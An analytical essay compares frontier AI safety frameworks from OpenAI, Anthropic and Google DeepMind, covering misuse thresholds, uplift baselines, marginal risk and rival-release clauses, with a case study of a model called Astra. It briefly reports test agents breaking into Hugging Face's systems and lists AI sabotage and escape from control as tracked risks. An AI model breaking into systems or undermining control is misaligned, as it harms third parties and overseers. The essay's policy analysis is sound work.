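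A developer may leave out even a very severe harm because it is hard to measure. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its main list to a list of "research categories", for which it is still developing threat models and tests. It explained that fissile material is difficult to get, and that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. Obstacles to building a bomb are a reason to worry less, unlike obstacles to testing a model. The list of tracked categories doesn't show which kind of obstacle explains why a harm is missing.

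The criteria may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 framework when it gave Astra that rating on 1 September.

### How the companies' lists differ

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document alongside its Preparedness Framework to explain how it complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines risk to include a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework.

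Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new ones. Of the other two, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage the people relying on them, and the other concerns AI that automates research. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.4 was still current on 2 December.

| Risk | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
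|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Risk tiers | Two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Listed, under study | No threshold |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Risk tiers | No threshold |
| Manipulation | Left out | Listed, without tiers | No threshold |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Part of loss of control | Threshold |
| AI that escapes or undermines control | Research categories | Exploratory tiers | Threshold |

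Google DeepMind takes manipulation further than either of them, with a capability level for it that the company calls exploratory.

What each company counts as serious enough to list explains more of this than differences between the models, since the companies sell rather similar products. Anthropic reserves the policy for the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. OpenAI asks whether thousands of people could die, and in its compliance document whether 50 could. The lists are therefore a poor guide to which misuse is most common, or even to which misuse a company tries to prevent.

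### Persuasion, in and out of the framework

OpenAI once took persuasion very seriously as a risk, but dropped it when its criteria changed. The first version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) made persuasion one of four tracked categories, beside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The company reasoned, much as the 2018 report had about spear phishing, that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, and that a model could produce persuasive content up to its own level of skill with almost no effort.

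OpenAI set four levels for persuasion. At "medium", a model would be about as persuasive as a typical opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a random person. At "high", it would match a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. At "critical", it could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The company would release a model only if it scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place, so a high persuasion score alone could have stopped a release.

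In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and mentioned its work on standards and state laws for showing where content came from. It already prohibited using its products to manipulate political views, and it investigated influence operations. It also said that persuasion did not fit its criteria, which by then counted only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage as severe harm. Shevlane and colleagues had included political disruption in their definition of extreme harm, but OpenAI's definition excludes a manipulated election that causes no severe physical or economic harm.

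*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions from outside the company. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion might be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that makes tools against manipulated media, called it a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said more generally that it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their models were getting closer to it.

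An anonymous AI safety researcher thought OpenAI's decision was reasonable. He said persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and was a vaguer risk than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Goldman and Kahn added that persuasive ability is not necessarily harmful. Researchers at Cornell and MIT had found that conversations with a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories.

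Persuasion may be easier to measure than the anonymous researcher suggested. Google DeepMind was already testing language models for manipulation in 2023, according to Shevlane and colleagues. In one of its tests, a game called Make-me-say, the model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a word the testers have picked. The researchers at Cornell and MIT also detected an effect on real people.

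But tests like these cover individual conversations, and OpenAI reasonably argues that much of the problem lies outside the model. A propagandist would still have to get large numbers of people to talk to the model or read what it wrote. A company can look for such a campaign after release, whereas a test before release would not show whether anyone could organise one. This is a good reason to monitor how people use a model but a weaker reason to stop measuring persuasion, since a propagandist who did find an audience could do more damage with a more persuasive model.

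Persuasion has since returned in a weaker form. OpenAI's compliance document from May 2026 lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as a systemic risk. The company describes its approach as exploratory and still prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. It estimates probability and severity for the other three categories but not yet for this one. OpenAI probably added the category more because of legal requirements than because it changed its mind.

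### Frequent harms and usage policies

The companies say they deal with the remaining harms elsewhere. Anthropic writes that its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts address concerns other than catastrophe. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

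Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, but according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks. Checking who users are is a practical answer to the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, because it lets the company block more criminals while hindering defenders less. Anthropic also extended its rules and safeguards to new ways of breaking widely used encryption, in *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*. The four criminals in the hospital case would probably run into the blocks on cybersecurity work.

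So the companies still work on frequent, moderate harms, but mostly leave them out of the formal decision about whether to release a model. OpenAI has promised to test each frontier model in its tracked categories, publish the findings and hold back a model that reaches a threshold until the safeguards are good enough. Neither OpenAI's Preparedness Framework nor Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a similar promise for fraud or sexual deepfakes. A company may test for them anyway, but outsiders have no stated threshold to judge the results by. Safeguards that exist only outside these policies are also easier to change. Anthropic's board has to approve any change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company has to publish it, but those rules don't cover safeguards outside the policy.

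This arrangement makes some sense for fraud, where banks and police see the crime more clearly than a developer does. It makes less sense where the harm is immediate and the later stages of the Misuse Chain work badly, as with sexual images that spread within hours. Usage policies are also hard to enforce against people who run a model on their own computers, because they have no account for a company to close. Anderljung and Hazell noted that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, could turn off its safety filter by removing a few lines of code.

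## How a capability threshold is built and where the attacker remains in it

A developer that tracks a risk must also decide how capable a model has to be before stronger safeguards apply. Google DeepMind's procedure for this, set out in version 3.1 of its framework (April 2026), starts with an imagined attack and ends with a decision about release. The company calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

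### From an imagined attack to a release decision

Staff first look for areas where a model could contribute to severe harm, using the company's own lists of risks, its experts and outside research. For misuse, they have settled on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They then write specific scenarios for each area and trace the main paths from the model to the harm.

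They then work out the smallest set of capabilities that would open such a path. Suppose an attack takes six steps, and people with modest training can already manage four with textbooks and a search engine. A model that explains only those four adds almost nothing. The threshold should be set at the point where a model can get the same people through the other two, because that opens the path. A company that waited until a model could carry out all six would act too late.

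The next step is to define the level in words. A model reaches DeepMind's CBRN level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift in the company's reference scenarios to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The level describes what the model could do without safeguards. In the April version, DeepMind added a lower threshold for CBRN weapons, called a Tracked Capability Level. It applies to the same actors, but to attacks whose harm would be significant rather than severe.

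DeepMind calls its tests for these levels early warning evaluations. They cover the scenarios that staff wrote at the start, and testers give the model extra tools and computing power to see what people could build with it. DeepMind points out that others may work much harder than its testers to draw out a model's abilities, so the tests have to be conservative.

A model could also pass a Critical Capability Level between two assessments, so DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each one. If experts expect a model to reach the level at about 80 points on some test, and scores have been rising by about 10 points per assessment, an alert at 70 would give the company roughly one assessment's notice. If scores began to jump by 25 points at a time, that margin would be too small, and DeepMind may then test more often or move the alert.

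When a model triggers an alert, staff examine it more closely and draw up a response plan, which usually adds safeguards. If they conclude that the model is still far from the capability level, they may move the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable when a test turns out to be easier than the real task. But a company in a hurry to release could also move the threshold to avoid adding safeguards, and outsiders can't easily check whether a change was justified, because DeepMind's framework doesn't give the alert thresholds.

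DeepMind uses two groups of safeguards. Security measures protect the weights from theft and tampering. Deployment measures make the released model harder to misuse, for example by training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring accounts and fixing weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Staff test these measures and then judge the remaining risk. For a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level, they also write a safety case, an assessable argument that the severe risks have fallen to an acceptable level. An internal governance body decides whether the risk is acceptable.

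For misuse, DeepMind requires that decision only before an external release, so staff can keep developing and using the model internally without it. The company gives no number for acceptable risk and writes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

### The wording of six thresholds

Outsiders can't see most of this procedure, but they can read the levels. The table splits six of them into the same five parts. The six levels come from Anthropic's July 2026 policy, DeepMind's April 2026 framework and OpenAI's April 2025 framework.

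| Threshold | Actor | Task | Baseline | Size of effect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | None stated | The model can "significantly help" | Serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | The model replaces one of a small number of leading specialists | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
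| Google DeepMind, CBRN level 1 | Low to medium resourced actors | The company's reference scenarios | No generative AI | Enough uplift to cause the stated harm | Additional expected harm at "severe scale" |
| Google DeepMind, cyber level 1 | None named | High-impact cyberattacks | No generative AI | "Sufficient uplift" to cause the stated harm | Additional expected harm at "severe scale" |
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | More likely and more frequent terror attacks |
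| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | None named | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets | None stated | The model works without human intervention, or from a high-level goal alone | Possible catastrophe, for example through hacked military or industrial systems |

"Counterfactual" assistance is help that the person would not have had otherwise. The result depends heavily on the baseline, as the hospital example showed. OpenAI's entries for harm come from a separate column of its framework, where the company explains the risk behind each level.

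Four of the six levels include an actor, described by skill, money or both, but none mentions why the actor wants a weapon. A religious sect, a blackmailer and a lone man with a grudge all count as the same "novice" if they had the same chemistry training. Motive comes up only in OpenAI's explanation of the risk, where OpenAI refers to "terror events by non-state actors".

The target has also mostly disappeared from the thresholds. Neither of Anthropic's weapons thresholds specifies whom the weapon would hit. Cybersecurity thresholds still describe the target by how hard it is to attack, much as the attacker is still described by skill. OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks, which is not in the table, refers to "reasonably hardened targets", while its Critical level refers to "hardened" ones. The hospital in the earlier example is less well defended than either, and neither level takes into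 account why the four criminals chose it.

Developers have a sensible reason to include the attacker's skill in a threshold and leave out the motive. Uplift depends on skill, because a novice may gain a lot from laboratory advice that an expert already knows. Instructions work equally well for people with good and bad intentions. Skill is also easier to test, because testers can recruit biology graduates for an experiment but can hardly recruit terrorists. But motive affects how many people will attempt an attack, and therefore how much harm a given uplift leads to.

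A capability threshold is usually written with real attackers in mind. Anthropic, for example, says in a footnote that it focuses on the sorts of teams "that would be realistic for real-world threat actors". To judge what is realistic, it must have had some view of who these actors are and what they want, but the threshold itself describes the teams only by their budget and PhDs.

The actor also changes as the levels rise, partly reflecting how much of the work the model still leaves to people. At the lower levels for chemical and biological weapons, the model helps novices make something that already exists. Anthropic's higher threshold concerns a well-funded team making something new. OpenAI's Critical level for these weapons can be met if the model either enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or completes the whole process with connected laboratory equipment and no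 human intervention.

### Safeguards to match the attacker

The attacker's grade also helps decide how strong the safeguards must be. For its CBRN level, DeepMind recommends what it calls Security Level 2+. This is the second security level in a scheme by the research organisation RAND, plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The extra measures may include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and simulated attacks by skilled intruders.

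DeepMind gives two reasons for choosing this level. Certain CBRN attacks are hard to defend against, so a theft or leak of the model's weights could do great damage. But the actors who would gain most from the model have low to medium resources and are unlikely to pose a serious threat of stealing the weights, at least compared with the capable groups that RAND calls OC3.

This argument is good when the thieves want the weights for themselves, but weaker when one group steals them and another uses them. A skilled group might steal the weights for money or prestige and then post them online, where any novice could download them. DeepMind mentions leaks as a danger, but the likelihood of a leak is hard to judge from the eventual user's resources. The measures against insiders and well-resourced groups partly address this problem.

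DeepMind's cybersecurity threshold doesn't name an attacker, but DeepMind considers one when it chooses how securely to protect the model's weights. It thinks well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks. It still recommends security Level 2+, because it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage from a theft and thinks stronger security would hold back innovation too much. If it had considered only who might steal the weights, it would probably have chosen a higher security level.

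Anthropic pays closer attention to the attacker's resources, at least in its recommendations for the whole industry. For known weapons, a developer should be able to argue strongly that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require precautions against opportunistic theft of the model weights. For new weapons, the argument must also cover well-resourced and well-staffed attackers, and security would probably have to be around RAND's level 4.

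Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations on its own. For known weapons, it plans to maintain or improve its current protections, which include automated filters, controls on who may bypass them, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. For new weapons, it plans protections at least as strong, applied to a wider range of uses. The recommended standard therefore rises more than Anthropic's own commitment when the assumed attacker changes from a graduate to a team with millions of dollars. Anthropic explains that the overall risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones might set the pace.

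OpenAI designs its tests around the attacker in its threat model. It tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to try to find the full capability that this attacker could get out of the system. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the tests should include fine-tuning (further training), because an attacker could do that too. A company that underestimates the attacker will therefore test the model too gently and also protect it too weakly.

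### Astra and a level without an attacker

OpenAI decided quickly to place Astra at its Critical level. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, treated the company's newest models as High in cybersecurity. On 6 August, after several days of internal tests on Astra and based partly on expert opinions, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

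OpenAI acted before it had a firm finding. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring Astra for risky actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training and tests. It also planned tests with government agencies and some AI safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards.

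A separate incident makes it harder to tell how much of the delay the threshold caused. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. Afterwards, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, OpenAI added in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned training run was still on hold and many Astra workloads were waiting for better security.

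According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach. But on 1 September OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the breach to strengthen its training systems. The threshold probably explains the restrictions specific to Astra, and the breach probably explains much of the general pause.

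OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra met the Critical level. It first released Astra to a limited set of organisations and, in *GPT-6 Astra*, promised paying ChatGPT users access over the following days.

In the automated tests behind the Critical finding, Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark for writing attack code for known flaws. Since those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In the expert-led tests, the model broke into a browser. It also found new flaws in a well-protected operating system and turned them into a working attack.

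This is strong evidence because the model attacked real software rather than answering questions about it. But the level refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI described expert tests on only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI based its conclusion on all the evidence together, as its framework allows, and if it stretched the wording, it did so out of caution.

The Critical threshold for cybersecurity doesn't specify an attacker. The closest it comes is whoever supplies the "high level desired goal". It also doesn't compare people who have the model with people who don't, so OpenAI could make its finding without an uplift study. This makes the threshold easier to test than one about novices, because staff only need to find out what the model can do. But they can't design the safeguards around a particular level of attacker, so OpenAI had to consider every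 malicious user, as well as the possibility that the model would cause harm without one.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the framework also left the response to a Critical model largely open. OpenAI had written that it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August it let some work on Astra continue under stricter controls. This kept the promise only if those controls met a Critical standard, which the framework leaves to OpenAI to judge.

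OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Instead, it applied the April 2025 text to Astra, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* had already reported that a rewrite was in progress. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its safety practices for training in late September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) still has separate evaluations for High and Critical capabilities. The company does not appear to have published a replacement for the April 2025 text by early December.

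### How much help is "meaningful"?

Much of the wording in these thresholds is vague. OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical weapons depends on "meaningful" assistance to novices, but OpenAI doesn't say how many novices or how much assistance. Anthropic's "significantly" and DeepMind's "sufficient" have the same problem.

Suppose 1,000 novices attempt a task. One model raises the number who succeed from 1 to 4, which quadruples the success rate but adds only 3 successes. Another raises it from 200 to 260, which adds 60 successes but is a relative increase of only 30%. A company could reasonably call either effect meaningful, or neither.

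DeepMind's phrase "additional expected harm" is a little more helpful, because it suggests a calculation:

additional expected harm per year = attempts per year × increase in the chance of success × harm per success

The first model raises the chance of success by 0.3 percentage points. If each success would kill 50,000 people and there were 10 attempts a year, the model would add 10 × 0.003 × 50,000 = 1,500 expected deaths a year. With one attempt every ten years, it would add 15. Testing the model can help estimate only the increase in the chance of success. The number of attempts depends on how many people want to carry out an attack, which is what the thresholds leave out about the attacker.

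Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say precisely in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It prefers to ask developers for a strong argument that the risk is low, but concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

OpenAI does set numbers at a later stage. Each of its automated tests has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests a model may have reached a capability level. The framework doesn't give these scores. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs them with other evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leaders can reject. OpenAI therefore interprets its own vaguely worded thresholds.

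Companies can set quite precise thresholds when there is no outside attacker. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress. OpenAI's Critical level for the same risk includes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Both companies can observe their own researchers, and DeepMind likewise says it may use its own rate of progress as evidence. Because companies can't observe novices trying to build a weapon, some of the vagueness in misuse thresholds reflects ignorance, and a rule such as "5 percentage points of uplift" would be hard to justify.

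Fewer levels can also make a policy less informative. The first version of OpenAI's framework had low and medium levels as well, which OpenAI removed because they played no part in how the framework operated. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that the removed levels had given readers a scale for comparing models. DeepMind, by contrast, added a level with its lower threshold for CBRN weapons.

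Outsiders cannot hold a company to a threshold that depends on a word like "meaningful". Vague wording has sometimes led companies to act early, as when OpenAI restricted work on Astra before it was sure of the result, but a less careful company could use the same wording to justify waiting. Developers could reduce the problem without claiming to know the true risk. They could publish the scores that would trigger a decision, the skills they assume the novice has, and a rough estimate of how many people would attempt an attack, so that critics could dispute the figures.

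## What uplift is measured against

To turn a measured uplift into an estimate of risk, an analyst has to combine it with facts about attackers and targets. The calculation built on DeepMind's phrase "additional expected harm" did this for a single kind of attacker. A fuller version adds up all the kinds:

expected harm = sum over actor types of (number of actors × chance that one attempts × chance of success given an attempt and the current defences × harm per success)

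added risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm at the baseline

Both framings contribute to this formula. The older taxonomies cover the actors, what they would attack and how well the target can defend itself. An uplift test measures only the change in the chance of success, with attempts and defences held fixed.

### An invented example

Suppose that 1,000 novices and 10 expert groups might carry out some attack in a given year. All the figures here are invented.

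| | Novices | Expert groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 1,000 | 10 | |
| Share that attempts | 1% | 10% | |
| Attempts | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Chance of success at the baseline | 0.1% | 20% | |
| Chance of success with the model | 1% | 25% | |
| Expected successes at the baseline | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Expected successes with the model | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Rise | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

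The model adds more expected successes among novices than among experts, so the company might concentrate its safeguards on novices. But if half as many novices made an attempt, the model would add only 0.045 expected successes among them, and experts would become the bigger concern even though the model was the same. An uplift test couldn't detect this difference in attempts, because everyone in it attempts the task at the researchers' request.

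The table also treats all successes as equally harmful. If an expert group's attack did twice as much damage as a novice's, the experts' rise would count as 0.10 and outweigh the novices' rise even at the original rate of attempts.

Now suppose defenders respond to the model and halve every success rate in the row for people who have it, while attempts stay at their original rates. Novices then succeed 0.5% of the time and experts 12.5%, which gives 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.175 expected successes. That is fewer than the 0.21 expected before the model existed, although the uplift under fixed defences was positive for both groups.

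The model caused this fall only if it led the defenders to improve. If they would have made the same improvements without it, the baseline would also halve, to 0.105, and the model would still add 0.07. An analyst therefore has to decide which defences, as well as which tools, to include in the baseline.

### The baselines in use

The simplest baseline is the internet alone. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI uses a similar baseline for the lowest of three CBRN tiers, which covers models that offer little advantage over public information or search engines. This comparison is easy to set up because the people without the model only need internet access. But it is less stable than it looks, because many search engines now answer questions with AI.

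Google DeepMind says in a footnote that it measures the additional harm in its misuse levels against a baseline "without generative AI". It doesn't give a date, so it's unclear whether the comparison is with the internet of 2021 or with today's internet without chatbots. OpenAI is more precise and measures uplift to novices against the tools available in 2021. Those tools include GPT-3, released in 2020, but this probably makes little difference for weapons.

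Anthropic also uses a footnote to set the baseline for its threshold on new chemical and biological weapons, giving the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Any help those models gave is therefore part of the baseline and doesn't count towards a new model's uplift.

Finally, a company can compare its model with the models its rivals already offer. This baseline changes whenever a rival releases a better model, unlike a baseline fixed to the tools of 2021 or the models of 2023.

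*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes two kinds of baseline. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, and a "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper's review of developers' safety policies found that they did not consistently specify which kind they used. The label "pre-AI" is also rather loose, since the paper's example is technology from 2023, when millions of people were already using chatbots.

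### How small steps add up

A moving baseline can hide a large increase in risk. Suppose 2 in 100 attempts at some attack succeed without AI. Two companies take turns releasing models, and each new model adds 3 percentage points to the success rate. Each company has promised stronger safeguards if its model adds at least 5 points over the best model already available.

After six releases, 20 in 100 attempts succeed, ten times as many as without AI, but neither company has had to strengthen its safeguards. The companies correctly measured each release as adding 3 points, but neither had any reason to add up the six increases, which total 18. If they had used the original 2 in 100 as the baseline, the second release would have crossed the threshold with a rise of 6 points.

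A fixed baseline solves this problem but creates others. It gets harder to reproduce each year, because researchers will struggle to find volunteers who still work as people did before chatbots. A company also learns little from it about the effect of a particular release. A mediocre new model might show a large uplift over the tools of 2021 even though everyone already has access to something better. A government needs the fixed baseline to measure how much danger AI has added, but a company deciding whether one more release would matter also needs a comparison with what is already on the market. Researchers could get both figures from one experiment by giving one group no AI, another the best existing model, and a third the new model.

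### Two meanings of marginal risk

People use the term "marginal risk" for both comparisons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses it to compare a model with older tools. In its report on which risks belong in safety frameworks, the Forum describes a model with heightened marginal risk as more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Anthropic uses the term to compare its systems with rivals, and defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

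In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, the research organisation GovAI considers it generally sensible to measure risk against a baseline such as having no AI model. It distinguishes this from the more recent practice of comparing risk with competitors, under which companies may weaken their safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones.

The sixth model in the example above adds 18 points over older tools and 3 points over rival models, so a company could truthfully describe the model's marginal risk as large or small. A small gain over older tools is reassuring because it means that AI has not made the attack much easier, whereas a small gain over rival models may only mean that another company has already released a dangerous model.

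### Kapoor and colleagues' six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method for assessing the marginal risk of open models, which is the risk they add to what already existed. Anyone can download an open model's weights, and the developer can't recall the copies or, by default, see how people use them. Critics worried that this would make misuse much worse.

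They based the method on threat modelling in computer security. It has six steps:

1. Name the kind of misuse, describe how someone would carry it out, and say who the likely actors are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Give evidence of what open models add to the risk, given those defences.
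5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with new measures.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

This method is broader than an uplift test. Like the older taxonomies, it starts with an actor and an attack vector, and it considers both existing defences and possible future ones. In phishing, for example, email filters may catch a deceptive message whether a person or a model wrote it, so an open model that writes good messages may add less risk than its skill suggests. The method doesn't require an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack, although an analyst could add one at the first or second step.

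Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Four of the seven, on spear phishing, cybersecurity, disinformation and biological weapons, did not address the fourth step at all. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that these studies were not enough on their own to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

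The baseline matters in the biological case because a language model could give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but so could the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cited two early experiments in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. If those results were right, the internet alone and the best models of 2023 were nearly the same baseline for that part of the task. A company's choice between them hardly mattered then, but it matters more as models improve.

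Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves. One was software that finds security flaws automatically. They concluded that open models posed a low marginal risk over older tools, which attackers and defenders had used for years before language models. They knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models to find flaws automatically. Defenders could use the models too, for instance to improve fuzzing, which looks for flaws by feeding a program unusual inputs.

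The other case was sexual images altered to show real people without their consent. This problem also existed before open image models, and one Telegram bot had already used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 such images of women. But users could adapt open models to depict a particular person, and once somebody shared an adapted model, people without special skills could use it easily. Some of the models ran on an iPhone, so stopping their spread was no longer feasible. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk and few good defences, though they thought platforms could act against the adapted models and the images.

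This is almost the reverse of OpenAI's priorities, since OpenAI tracks cyberattacks and appears to leave out sexual deepfakes. The two assessments are compatible because Kapoor and colleagues looked at how much open models had added so far, while OpenAI looks for the worst harm a future model could plausibly cause.

Their finding on security flaws may also be out of date. It rested on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, which Astra's attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system in 2026 tests put in doubt. Astra's weights are not public, so the tests do not show that open models now add a large risk, but they are a good reason to repeat the analysis.

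The method leaves the choice of comparison open. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes an earlier policy brief that invited people to measure the marginal risk of open models against either closed models or older technologies, and Kapoor and colleagues allow both. They warn against assuming that a closed model is safe, because people can get around its safeguards too. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't weigh a model's benefits or account for unforeseen risks, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model.

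### What the companies may do when a rival goes first

DeepMind and OpenAI use a fixed baseline in some of their thresholds, but they consider rival models when they choose safeguards. A model could therefore cross a threshold because it adds a great deal over older tools, and the company could still release it with modest safeguards because a rival's model is just as dangerous.

DeepMind's rule is the most flexible of the three. If another company's public model has reached the same capability level with less effective safeguards, DeepMind reasons that releasing its own model is less likely to increase the risk materially. It may also secure a model's weights less strongly than it recommends if its security matches what others apply to similar models. The framework does not commit DeepMind to announcing when it relies on either argument.

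OpenAI sets stricter conditions. Its Safety Advisory Group always considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also allows it to lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

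Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause could lead to this, but OpenAI would still need safeguards stronger than its rival's. The company may change these conditions when it revises the framework.

Anthropic's rule for loosening its own restrictions has changed the most. According to Williams and Freund, the first version of its policy, in 2023, allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it if any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to act.

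Williams and Freund say the February 2026 switch to industry-wide recommendations changed Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards that it might lower if others did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. They add that Anthropic has not lowered any safeguards already in place.

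The current policy also sets requirements for Anthropic's Risk Report if the company finds that the risk from the whole industry is high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little risk beyond that of rival models. The report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits Anthropic expects, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about low added risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy can approve it.

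Anthropic has promised to delay its own models as needed to meet a high standard if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. Both promises apply only to models that cross its threshold for automated AI research, so a model that only helped novices make a known weapon would not trigger them. Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, though it might not delay a model to do so.

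### Does one company's restraint matter?

The formula helps explain the argument for these rules. If attackers can already use a rival's model with weak safeguards, the baseline includes their higher chance of success. A second company that withholds an equally capable model barely reduces that chance, and its legitimate users lose the benefits. Anthropic already worries that the least careful developers would set the pace, and it adds that a company that stopped alone would lose its ability to do safety research.

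This argument depends on whether attackers can switch to the rival's model. That model has to be about as good at the particular task, accessible to the same people, and remain available. If its weights are public, nobody can withdraw it, and the argument is fairly strong. If it runs as an online service, the rival could fix its safeguards at any time, and a company that had weakened its own in response would then be the easier source of help. DeepMind and OpenAI both consider a rival's safeguards, but neither company's rule distinguishes between these two cases.

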